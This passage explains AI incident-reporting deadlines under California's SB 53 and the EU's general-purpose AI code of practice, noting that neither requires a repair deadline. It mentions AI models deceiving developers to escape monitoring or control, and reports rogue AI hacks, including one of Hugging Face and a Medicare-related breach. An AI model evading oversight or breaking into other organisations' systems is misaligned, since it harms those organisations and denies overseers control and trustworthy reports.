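California and the European Union have set deadlines for telling the authorities about serious incidents. Neither sets a deadline for repairing the model.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. As enacted, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives them 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

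The law defines critical safety incidents narrowly. They include:

- death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, or by unauthorised access to its weights;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in a single incident;
- a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring or control, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

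None of the failures in the table clearly meets this definition. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law also did not cover OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend the law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could break through another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Such monitoring might shorten the time to detection, which the existing deadline doesn't affect because it starts only when the developer discovers the incident.

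If SB 53 had applied in the Medicare case, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August at the latest, two weeks before it emailed Services Australia. The 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach would not have counted toward the deadline. The report would have gone to California, not Australia, and would have been exempt from California's public records law.

The EU's deadlines for reporting serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models are in a code of practice. Companies sign the code's safety chapter voluntarily. Signatories must send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then an update every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose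 AI Code of Practice*, the first report is due within two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

The reports must describe the root cause and any corrective action, so the authorities can follow the repair. But a developer could leave an incident unresolved for a year and still meet every reporting deadline by sending the first report and 13 updates. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish and follow their own procedures for responding to critical safety incidents. A developer could commit to a repair deadline in those procedures, but the law does not require one.
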